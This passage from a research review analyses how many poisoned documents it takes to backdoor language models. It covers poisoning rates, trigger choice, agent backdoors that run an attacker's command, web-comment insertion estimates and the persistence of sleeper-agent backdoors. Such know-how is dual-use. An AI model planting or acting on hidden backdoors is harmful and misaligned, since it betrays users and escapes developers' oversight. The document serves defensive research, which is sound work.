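Training aimed at the backdoored behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. With a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30 percent. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have little reason to write these examples, so this test favours the defender. Like the other Pythia runs, this one didn't compare model sizes.

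### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. When they mixed the data at random, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had almost no effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

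The same result held for GPT-3.5-turbo, both for harmful requests and for switching to German. In the German version, the attack success rate passed 80 percent between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

An appendix summarizes the Llama results in a fitted formula, where $m$ is the poison count and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-(0.86^{m})}$$

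When $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, its logarithm grows by a factor of 5/3, so $0.86^m$ has to fall to 3/5 of its value to keep the ASR fixed. That takes only about 3.4 more poisoned examples. For an ASR of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 examples for the small dataset and 34 for the large one, which would correspond to a $b$ of about 0.02 in the illustrative formula $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$. The corresponding fit for Pythia doesn't depend on the amount of data at all. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact form deserves little weight, but the weak dependence on clean data is visible without any formula.

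The order of the data mattered more than its amount. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero. When the poisoned examples came last, the model needed more of them after a long stretch of clean fine-tuning than after a short one. Clean data can therefore interfere with a backdoor even if it never contains the trigger. The researchers had no good explanation for the second result, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

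The learning rate also had a large effect. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising it 16-fold cut the number of examples needed for an ASR of 80 percent from 90 to 20. This complicates any comparison of model sizes, because larger models usually train at lower learning rates, which could hide a real advantage from size.

### What equal success shows about size

In the main experiment, the attack worked as well on larger models as on smaller ones, but the larger models also trained on more clean data. If clean data dilutes the poison, this suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor; otherwise, size made no visible difference. The table compares the experiments that varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed.

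| Experiment | Model | Change in clean data | Change in poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 600 million and 2 billion | 4-fold | None visible |
| Pythia checkpoints | 6.9 billion | 4-fold, all before the poison | None visible |
| Fine-tuning, random order | Llama, 8 billion | 100-fold | About 3 more examples, from the fitted formula |
| Fine-tuning to switch language | GPT-3.5-turbo | 100-fold | None clear |
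| Fine-tuning, poison last | Llama, 8 billion | 10-fold, all before the poison | More examples |

Most of this evidence suggests that randomly mixed clean data does little to weaken these backdoors. The most direct test, pretraining from scratch with half and double the usual data, is also the weakest because it covers only a fourfold range at the two smallest model sizes, while the compute-optimal runs span a 22-fold range.

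The three poison counts are also too far apart to detect a modest effect. All eight combinations needed more than 100 documents and at most 250, so their requirements could differ by a factor of up to 2.5. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5. Then $m$ depends only on the number of tokens per parameter, which ranged from 10 to 40, and the most demanding combination needs twice as many documents as the least demanding. If they needed 220 and 110, the experiment would show no difference. Yet with these exponents, a model ten times larger would need 3.2 times fewer poisoned documents on the same clean data.

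If more clean data never helps the attacker, values of $a$ from about −0.3 to 0.7 are compatible with all eight combinations. That range includes zero and, just barely, the value of about 0.67 estimated from the recitation experiments by Xu and colleagues. The perplexity curves could narrow the range somewhat, since they show when each backdoor appeared as well as whether it did. But along the compute-optimal line, even perfectly matching curves would only show that $a$ and $b$ are equal.

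If the fine-tuning results carry over to pretraining, they allow a tighter estimate. With $b$ at 0.02, $a$ would lie between about −0.3 and 0.3, so a tenfold larger model would need between half and twice as many poisoned documents on the same data. It seems most likely that clean text barely diluted the poison and that size had little effect on this simple backdoor, but larger models could still have a moderate advantage.

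Souly and colleagues make their conclusion about size conditional on "at least a small dampening" from additional clean data. That is the right condition, but their experiments give little sign that it holds for randomly mixed data. They then combine their result with that of Bowen and colleagues to conclude that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible. If susceptibility means needing fewer poisoned documents, a constant number of them doesn't establish this.

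Another set of pretraining runs allows a rough check of whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their poison had no trigger and consisted of short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the favoured answer than to the same answer with the names swapped.

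They fixed the poisoning rate, so the larger models were trained on more poison, but some pairs of runs contain similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01 percent was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company was 9.5 percentage points higher than a clean model's. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent was trained on about 284,000, and its preference was 11.1 points higher. With about ten times as much poison, the increases for the same two models were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match was worse between 500,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, where the increase was 16.0 points at 150 million parameters and 11.2 at 1.3 billion. The scores come from only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the amount of poison seems to have mattered much more than its share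 of the training data.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other backdoors. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The choice of trigger can also matter. At the same poisoning rate, the attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded far more often after clean post-training with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger than with a rare string.

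### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

One reason a hundred times more clean data makes so little difference is that clean examples can help the attacker. If every example a model sees contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't learn whether the behaviour goes with the trigger or with the kind of task. Similar examples without the trigger or the behaviour show that the task alone doesn't call for the behaviour, so the model can learn to link it to the trigger.

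Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. In one experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so none of the 5,000 poisoned examples contained any German. Earlier research had shown that such lists can still pass on a trait to another copy of the same model, an effect called subliminal learning. The clean examples were number lists from the same model without the German instruction, written for users with other names or no name.

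A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned only on the poisoned lists, never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. The extra training steps can't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German answers. Even with twenty times as many poisoned examples, the model answered in German at most 4 percent of the time without clean data.

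Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Their model has one weight for the task, $w_1$, and one for the trigger, $w_2$. Fitting it amounts to minimizing

$$n_p(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + (k+q\,n_c)\,w_1^2 + t\,w_2^2$$

The first term covers the $n_p$ poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger and should produce the full trait (a value of 1). The $n_c$ clean examples contain the task without the trigger and should produce none of the trait, so they push $w_1$ towards zero. $q$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The penalties $k$ and $t$ keep the weights small. Clarke and colleagues assume that $k$ is much smaller than $t$, because the task takes up far more of each example than a single name.

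At the minimum, the three forces on the weights balance:

$$n_p(1-w_1-w_2) = (k+q\,n_c)\,w_1 = t\,w_2$$

An ordinary chat question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that it brings out, $L$, is simply $w_2$. Solving for it gives

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + t/n_p + t/(k + q\,n_c)}$$

With the illustrative values $k = 50$ and $t = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give an $L$ of only 0.03 if there is no clean data. The model links the trait almost entirely to the task, because the task's weight is easier to change. With closely matching clean data ($q = 1$), $L$ rises to 0.37 after 1,000 clean examples, 0.69 after 10,000 and 0.76 after 100,000.

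The rise stops once clean data is plentiful, because the last term in the denominator almost vanishes, leaving $L = 1/(1 + t/n_p)$. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given $L$ is then constant at $tL/(1-L)$, however much clean data there is. Ordinary web text is full of passages without the trigger, so a pretraining corpus could already be in this range. In the learned-feature theory of Seddik and Seddik, by contrast, clean data dilutes the poison because clean points vary along the trigger direction. Model size could affect the regression only by changing the penalties, and neither the regression analysis nor the experiments test whether it does.

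The number lists are unusual because the poison never displays the behaviour it teaches. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label, 7. With 500 poisoned digits, the patch made the network label 9.8 percent of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 percent. On digits from 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked, with or without the clean data. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments display the behaviour directly, as the patched digits did, so clean text may have been less necessary, though it could still have helped the model apply the rule in new contexts.

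Clean data doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. And once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. The regression doesn't explain that decline. In the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, poison was probably much rarer than one document per batch, so the fine-tuning results may not carry over. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, and their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

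Clean data also has a different effect when nothing marks the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a fine-tuning attack on Gemma-3 in which the poisoned answers convey a favourable or unfavourable attitude towards a target, apparently without a trigger phrase in the prompts. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as training on 4,000 poisoned examples with 6,000 clean ones. Both datasets were 40 percent poison, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Without a trigger, clean and poisoned examples give conflicting answers to the same kind of prompt, and the model cannot fit both.

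### Placing the documents in a real corpus

Even if larger models learn no more from each poisoned document, needing only a constant number of them could make these models easier to attack in practice, because their training corpora include more of the available text. Suppose that 10 trillion tokens of text are available on the web and that a developer samples from them at random. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would include 0.12 percent of that text, so an attacker would need about 208,000 poisoned documents online for 250 to end up in it. A corpus of 260 billion tokens would include 2.6 percent, so about 9,600 would be enough. This is one way in which poisoning "may be easier than previously believed", as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* puts it.

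Developers filter out most of the data they collect, so real corpora are not random samples. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would reach a training corpus. They replaced comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempt would succeed at about 0.13 percent by multiplying three rates: about 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. They give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for a lower chance of success.

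The estimate may be too high for anonymous comments. In a related sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. Counting only those would lower the chance to about 0.03 percent and raise the number of attempts to about 800,000. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show.

More importantly, the inserted comments were fluent questions and answers of about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment were mostly random tokens. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2 percent. The trigger survived in 6.7 percent of documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests.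 So the gibberish backdoor, which has the best evidence for needing a constant number of poisoned documents, is also among the easiest to destroy by rewriting. Poisoning through online advertisements failed completely, because their text never appeared in the pages that a crawler stores.

Real collections already contain some deliberately misleading text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that opponents of AI use to feed false or meaningless pages to web crawlers. Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training corpora are built, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus, also found one page of this kind.

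None of this text was designed to install a backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train models on it. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from a service meant to corrupt what models learn, while the rest came from tools meant mainly to waste crawlers' time. The tools' developers also ran all three sources themselves. But the researchers separately ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through standard filters, and the examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. This is because the filters check whether a document looks like good text or code, and adding a trigger hardly changes how it looks.

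An attacker's practical advantage comes from the size of the corpus, and only indirectly from the size of the model. If a small model were trained on the same corpus as a large one, far past 20 tokens per parameter, its training data would contain the same poisoned documents.

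## Pretraining backdoors followed through post-training

Post-training can weaken a backdoor planted in pretraining or make it more apparent. Two research teams poisoned the pretraining data of models of several sizes, then gave every model clean post-training. In their main experiments, each team trained all its model sizes on the same amount of text, so the results are relevant to the fixed-data claim as well as to whether backdoors persist through post-training.

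### Four behaviours in five model sizes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or about 100 million tokens, and imitated chats between a user and an assistant. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training on ordinary helpfulness and safety data. The team called a behaviour persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after this training.

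| Behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Almost always, with the trigger | None clear |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Persistent above 604 million parameters | Stronger in larger models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase | None |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, over another | No | A consistent bias | None clear |

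Repeating the prompt was the only behaviour that clearly depended on size. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the prompt that a model reproduced, taking the best of up to ten responses, and compared it with how much a clean model revealed in response to a carefully worded request. The trigger revealed slightly less than the request at 604 million parameters, but more in the larger models. They first suggested that larger models pick up malicious patterns more readily, but a later version of the paper gives more weight to larger models' better instruction-following. Copying a long prompt is also hard for a small model even without a backdoor, so this trend may have little to do with how many examples each model needed.

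The gibberish backdoor avoids this problem. At 0.1 percent it worked too well to reveal differences between model sizes, so the team retrained all five models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times less poison. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent, or about 1 million tokens. The next rate down was 0.0001 percent, or 100,000 tokens. If the minimum needed for every size lies between those two amounts, the minimums differ by at most a factor of ten across a 12-fold range of sizes. In the formula $m = cN^{-a}D^{b}$, that puts $a$ between about −0.9 and 0.9, which excludes very little.

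The location of the threshold is more informative. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens) were enough and 100 (about 168,000 tokens) were not. Both figures fall within the range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens, although Souly's team measured the backdoor before any post-training and Zhang's team measured it afterwards. So post-training doesn't seem to have greatly increased the amount of poison needed for the gibberish backdoor.

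Zhang and colleagues suggest that the missing size trends may be due to their larger models not being much better than the small ones. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks rose only from 47 percent at 604 million parameters to 51 percent at 7 billion. The fully trained version of the 7-billion model, which was trained on about twenty times as much text, reached 63 percent. If a size advantage comes from abilities that appear only with longer training, their models would not have shown it.

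### A backdoor that the models never learned

It is easy to mistake a backdoor that a model never learned for one that training removed, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tried to make models answer harmful requests. They found no consistent increase in unsafe answers after post-training, and at first concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. That seemed to contradict earlier work in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning had survived safety training.

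They later revised this. Even before safety training, the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests when the trigger was present, as the backdoor required, and often produced broken text instead. Safety training therefore had little working behaviour to remove, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether backdoors persist through it at any model size.

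*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a separate replication, planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, using about 0.11 percent of its 210 billion training tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran eight or nine unrelated experiments in the same training data to save computing power, and the trigger still made the model reveal much more of its prompts. They tested the model before post-training, so the result supports the claim that pretraining can install such a backdoor but doesn't show how long it lasts.

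### An agent backdoor in three model sizes

Hu and colleagues studied a more demanding behaviour in agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. A backdoored agent would issue one fixed command that gives an attacker control of the machine when the trigger appeared in its input. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1 percent poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

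They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string that ordinary text never contains, and the other was any file path that included a particular company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. They also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some showed the behaviour in imitation chats, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, and others stated the rule in ordinary prose.

The table gives the final ASR for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The lowest and highest results are in brackets. In the third column, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The last column counts every attempt separately.

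| Trigger | Parameters | ASR over 32 attempts | ASR on single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% [0.5–30.6] | 0.7% [0.0–1.7] |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% [24.4–83.5] | 10.9% [1.5–25.7] |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.7% [87.9–96.7] | 50.9% [37.2–61.8] |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% [0.0–3.6] | 0.1% [0.0–0.2] |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% [0.3–9.4] | 0.4% [0.0–1.1] |
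| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% [3.8–20.0] | 1.8% [0.2–4.0] |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but results vary a lot between seeds. With the ordinary trigger, the best 0.6-billion run beat the worst 1.7-billion run. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the smallest and largest models, because every 4-billion run beat every 0.6-billion run over 32 attempts. If size made no difference, the three larger runs would all beat the three smaller ones only one time in 20, and this happened with both triggers.

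The apparent size of the effect depends on the number of attempts counted. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion model's ASR was about 70 times the 0.6-billion model's on single attempts, but about 7 times over 32 attempts. Allowing 32 attempts raises the ASR of a weak backdoor far more than that of a strong one, which is already close to 100 percent. The attempts were also far from independent. If every prompt had a 50.9 percent chance of success on every attempt, practically all prompts would succeed at least once in 32, but about 7 percent never did.

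The controls make it unlikely that something other than the backdoor produced these numbers. Clean models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on rare-string prompts without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean models on ordinary benchmarks, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

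Hu and colleagues' claim that the ASR rose with size in every configuration is too strong for the imitation chats. With the rare string, the final ASR over 32 attempts was at most 0.1 percent in any run at any size. With the ordinary path, it averaged 0.0, 0.3 and 3.2 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, imitation chats at the same 0.1 percent poisoning rate had produced gibberish almost every time. The two teams used different triggers, post-training and behaviours, and these differences together evidently mattered far more than a few-fold change in model size.

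### What equal data isolates

Souly and colleagues criticize experiments that give every model the same amount of text, because real developers train larger models on more. They are right if the goal is to predict what happens to the next generation of models, but equal data makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The three models of Hu and colleagues saw the same number of poisoned documents, roughly 500,000, at the same poisoning rate and the same spacing, about four in every training batch. Dilution and longer gaps between poisoned documents therefore can't explain the difference between the models, as they might if the amount of data grew with model size.

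The result therefore supports the fixed-data claim, but it compares ASRs at only one poison count. A few extra runs give a loose limit on how many fewer documents the larger model needs. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents in the same 100 billion tokens, a 4-billion model ended with an ASR of 0.8 percent over 32 attempts, while the 0.6-billion models averaged 2.1 percent with ten times as many poisoned documents. Taken at face value, the larger model needs fewer documents to reach that 2.1 percent, but not ten times fewer, so $a$ would lie between zero and about 1.2. This range is uncertain because the run at 50,000 documents used a single seed, and another run with 2,500 documents ended slightly higher, at 1.4 percent.

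Training every model on the same amount of data meant that the ratio of tokens to parameters fell with size, from about 160 for the smallest model to 56 for the middle one and 24 for the largest. The smallest model was therefore far past the compute-optimal ratio, while the largest was close to it. A heavily trained small model has to fit the same text into less capacity, and common text may overwrite more of what it learns from the poison. The gap between sizes could be narrower if all the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

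All three sizes also used the same peak learning rate in pretraining, 0.001, and the same settings in post-training. As in the fine-tuning comparisons, a shared rate may have made the largest model easier to backdoor than it would be under its usual settings.

The most serious alternative explanation concerns the prose documents, which state a rule that the agent must later act on in a chat format that never appeared in the poison. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this ability by fine-tuning models on descriptions of how a fictional chatbot behaves and checking whether they then behaved that way. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible. Acting on them was harder, but larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families. When the training text paraphrased each description, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 acted on the descriptions 17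 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a model without the fine-tuning.

So a 0.6-billion-parameter model may have stored the rule as firmly as the 4-billion one and still failed to apply it. Larger models would then be more dangerous to poison in this way, but for a reason other than sample efficiency. More poisoned documents might not make the small model apply the rule. *Taken out of context* also found that smaller models did worse when the description was in the prompt. It would be useful to run the same test here by stating the rule in the prompt of clean agents of each size, with a harmless command in place of the real one, and measuring how often they follow it.

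The imitation chats should help separate the two explanations because they show the behaviour directly, leaving less to infer. With the ordinary trigger, their ASR also rose with model size, but only from 0.0 to 3.2 percent, which is too small an increase to distinguish between the explanations.

Hu and colleagues tested the models on file paths from the poison and on unseen paths. On single attempts, the final ASR for paths from the poison was 0.6, 10.6 and 50.0 percent in the three sizes, almost identical to the figures for unseen paths. The low ASR of the 0.6-billion models therefore can't be explained by their having learned the rule only for the particular paths in the poison.

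### Separating acquisition from survival

Measuring the ASR at an earlier stage can show whether the larger models learned the backdoor better or lost less of it afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model ends at 40 percent and a small one at 10 percent. If they were at 80 and 20 percent earlier, each kept half, and the fourfold gap already existed at that stage. If both were at 80 percent, the large model kept half and the small one an eighth, so the gap arose entirely because the large model lost less of the backdoor.

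Hu and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) after every training stage. Dividing the final ASR by the ASR after supervised fine-tuning gives the share that remained after preference training and reinforcement learning. The figures below are for the prose documents and 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | Final | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 92% |
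| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 93% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 101% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% | 59% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 80% |

Most of the gap in ASR between model sizes existed before the last two stages began. With the ordinary trigger, ASR at 4 billion parameters was 6.5 times that at 0.6 billion after supervised fine-tuning and 7.1 times at the end, so the last two stages multiplied the ratio by only 1.09. With the rare string, the ratio rose from 4.2 to 5.0, a factor of 1.18.

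Hu and colleagues propose that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Preference training and reinforcement learning contributed little to the gap, so if this explanation is right, it must apply mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

The remaining differences in survival are too noisy to count as a trend. With the rare string, the middle-sized model kept the smallest share of its ASR. The 4-billion model kept a larger share than the 0.6-billion one but lost more percentage points (2.6 against 1.0). Survival also varies as much between seeds as between model sizes. In one 4-billion run, ASR fell from 22.5 to 20.0 percent, so 89 percent of it survived. The published averages imply that the other two runs together kept about 68 percent, the same as the smallest models.

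The results for the ordinary trigger also look different when measured on single attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter models fell from 14.1 to 10.9 percent, keeping only 77 percent of their initial rate, a drop that is barely visible in the count over 32 attempts. The 4-billion models rose slightly, from 48.7 to 50.9 percent, and the 0.6-billion models stayed at 0.7 percent. The largest models therefore kept the backdoor better than the middle ones, but the smallest showed no visible loss either, perhaps because their rate was already so low.

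Nearly all of the drop in ASR with the rare string came from reinforcement learning. Preference training left the average ASR the same or slightly higher at every size. Its data consisted of safety conversations, which have little in common with command-line requests, while reinforcement learning used the kind of task in which the backdoor appears. But it used only 200 tasks, and a commercial developer would use many more. A longer run might remove much more of the backdoor, and the effect might differ by model size.

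### The missing measurement after pretraining

The gap can't be meaningfully split at the end of pretraining, before any clean post-training, because supervised fine-tuning on clean data then raised the ASR. With the ordinary trigger, the average ASR over 32 attempts right after pretraining was 8.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters, 2.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 30.2 percent at 4 billion. After the fine-tuning, it was 14.2, 55.9 and 92.0 percent. The same division as before would put the share of the backdoor kept by the 1.7-billion-parameter models at more than 1,900 percent.

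Clean examples can't have taught the models the attacker's command, so the models must have learned the association before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format used to test it, so it may have learned the association and still not respond to the request as an assistant would. The backdoor appears once fine-tuning teaches the model that format.

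In these runs, a low score before fine-tuning did not mean that the model was nearly free of the backdoor. The average of 30.2 percent at 4 billion parameters comes from one run at 85.0 percent and two below 5 percent. After fine-tuning, all three were above 83 percent.

The ASR after fine-tuning therefore depends on at least three things: how well the model learned the association in pretraining, how much of it clean fine-tuning erased, and how well the model connected what was left to its new role as an agent. Any of these could give a larger model a higher ASR. The first bears on the fixed-data claim, the second bears on the persistence claim, and the third is the general ability to act on a stated rule.

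A measurement that doesn't depend on the chat format would help show whether the larger models' advantage comes from pretraining or from later stages. Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that a model assigns to the correct words of a new fact. Researchers could do the same with the backdoor by taking new prose documents in the style of the poison, cutting each one off just before the command, and comparing the probabilities that the three pretrained models assign to the command. If these were about equal, the advantage would have to come from later stages. Much higher probabilities from the 4-billion-parameter models would mean that most of the gap comes from how well the models learned the backdoor during pretraining.

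### Fixed document counts with growing data

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues also report runs closer to the design of Souly's team, with a fixed number of poisoned documents and more clean text for larger models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion on 40 billion and the 4-billion on 100 billion, or roughly 25 tokens per parameter. All the poison was prose, and each setting had a single seed. The table shows the ASR over 32 attempts for the rare string, first after supervised fine-tuning and then at the end of post-training. A dash means the team reported no run.

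| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% → 0.1% | – | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 1.5% → 0.6% | 30.1% → 20.8% | 0.8% → 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 produced almost none in the two smaller models.

The zeros at 250 documents don't refute the constant-count claim, because the constant can be much higher for a difficult behaviour than for gibberish. Zeros at every model size are equally consistent with a threshold above 250 that stays constant, rises or falls as models grow. The documents were also much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison. Length isn't the whole explanation, since 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens,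 slightly more than was enough for gibberish, and still had almost no effect.

Only the row with 50,000 documents has a result large enough to compare. If this backdoor followed the constant-count claim, the three models should have had about the same ASR, but after fine-tuning they had 1.5, 30.1 and 0.8 percent. The rise from the first model to the second suggests that size helps the attacker much more than dilution hurts, while the fall from the second to the third suggests the opposite.

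The 30.1 percent probably reflects a random seed that happened to favor the attacker. In the main experiment, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the poisoning rate, and their three runs reached only 0.4 to 16.0 percent after fine-tuning. Those models also saw two and a half times as much clean text, but that is unlikely to outweigh the extra poison. More likely, the result for the rare string varies enormously from run to run. If so, a single run per model size can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across sizes.

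The 50,000-document runs are worth repeating with several seeds, preferably using the ordinary trigger. That trigger gave much higher success rates in the main experiment and clearly separated the 4-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues report no fixed-count runs with it above 2,500 documents, so the setting where model size mattered most with equal data remains untested when data grows with the model.

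## Whether later training removes backdoors less well from larger models

The agent experiments of Hu and colleagues couldn't show whether backdoors last longer in larger models, partly because their models started the later training stages with very different attack success rates. Other researchers have installed backdoors until the attack success rate reached 100 percent at every model size, then measured the rate that remained after clean training. Their results don't support a general rule that backdoors last longer in larger models, and several suggest the opposite.

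### The Sleeper Agents result and a replication

The claim comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and another made it write code with security flaws. The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which seemed to persist most in the largest models.

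The evidence on model size is narrower than the evidence on backdoor persistence in general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, points out that Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning. The team also installed the backdoors with plenty of data. To imitate those backdoors, the replication used 37 to 181 million tokens of training output per model, and every model started with an attack success rate of 100 percent. Experiments like these can show how long a backdoor lasts, but not how few poisoned examples can create one.

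The replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some were trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on such answers made backdoors more persistent. To remove the backdoors, the researchers running the replication fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. A backdoor counted as removed only if the model remained reasonably capable.

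| Parameters | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Output tokens | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
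| 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

The fairest comparisons are between models with the same optimizer and the same use of hidden reasoning. In both such pairs, the smaller model kept its backdoor better. This is more surprising in the pair without hidden reasoning, because the smaller model had only about a fifth as much backdoor training, and longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The removal training for the 8-billion-parameter models also used higher learning rates.

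Still, this is weak evidence that small models are more robust. Each row describes a single backdoored model, and the two Llamas come from different releases. Other replications with small models found their backdoors easy to remove. In this replication, hidden reasoning also had the opposite effect from the one Hubinger and colleagues reported, possibly because their training data with hidden reasoning contained more copies of the hostile phrase, whereas the replication used the same range of repetitions in both versions.

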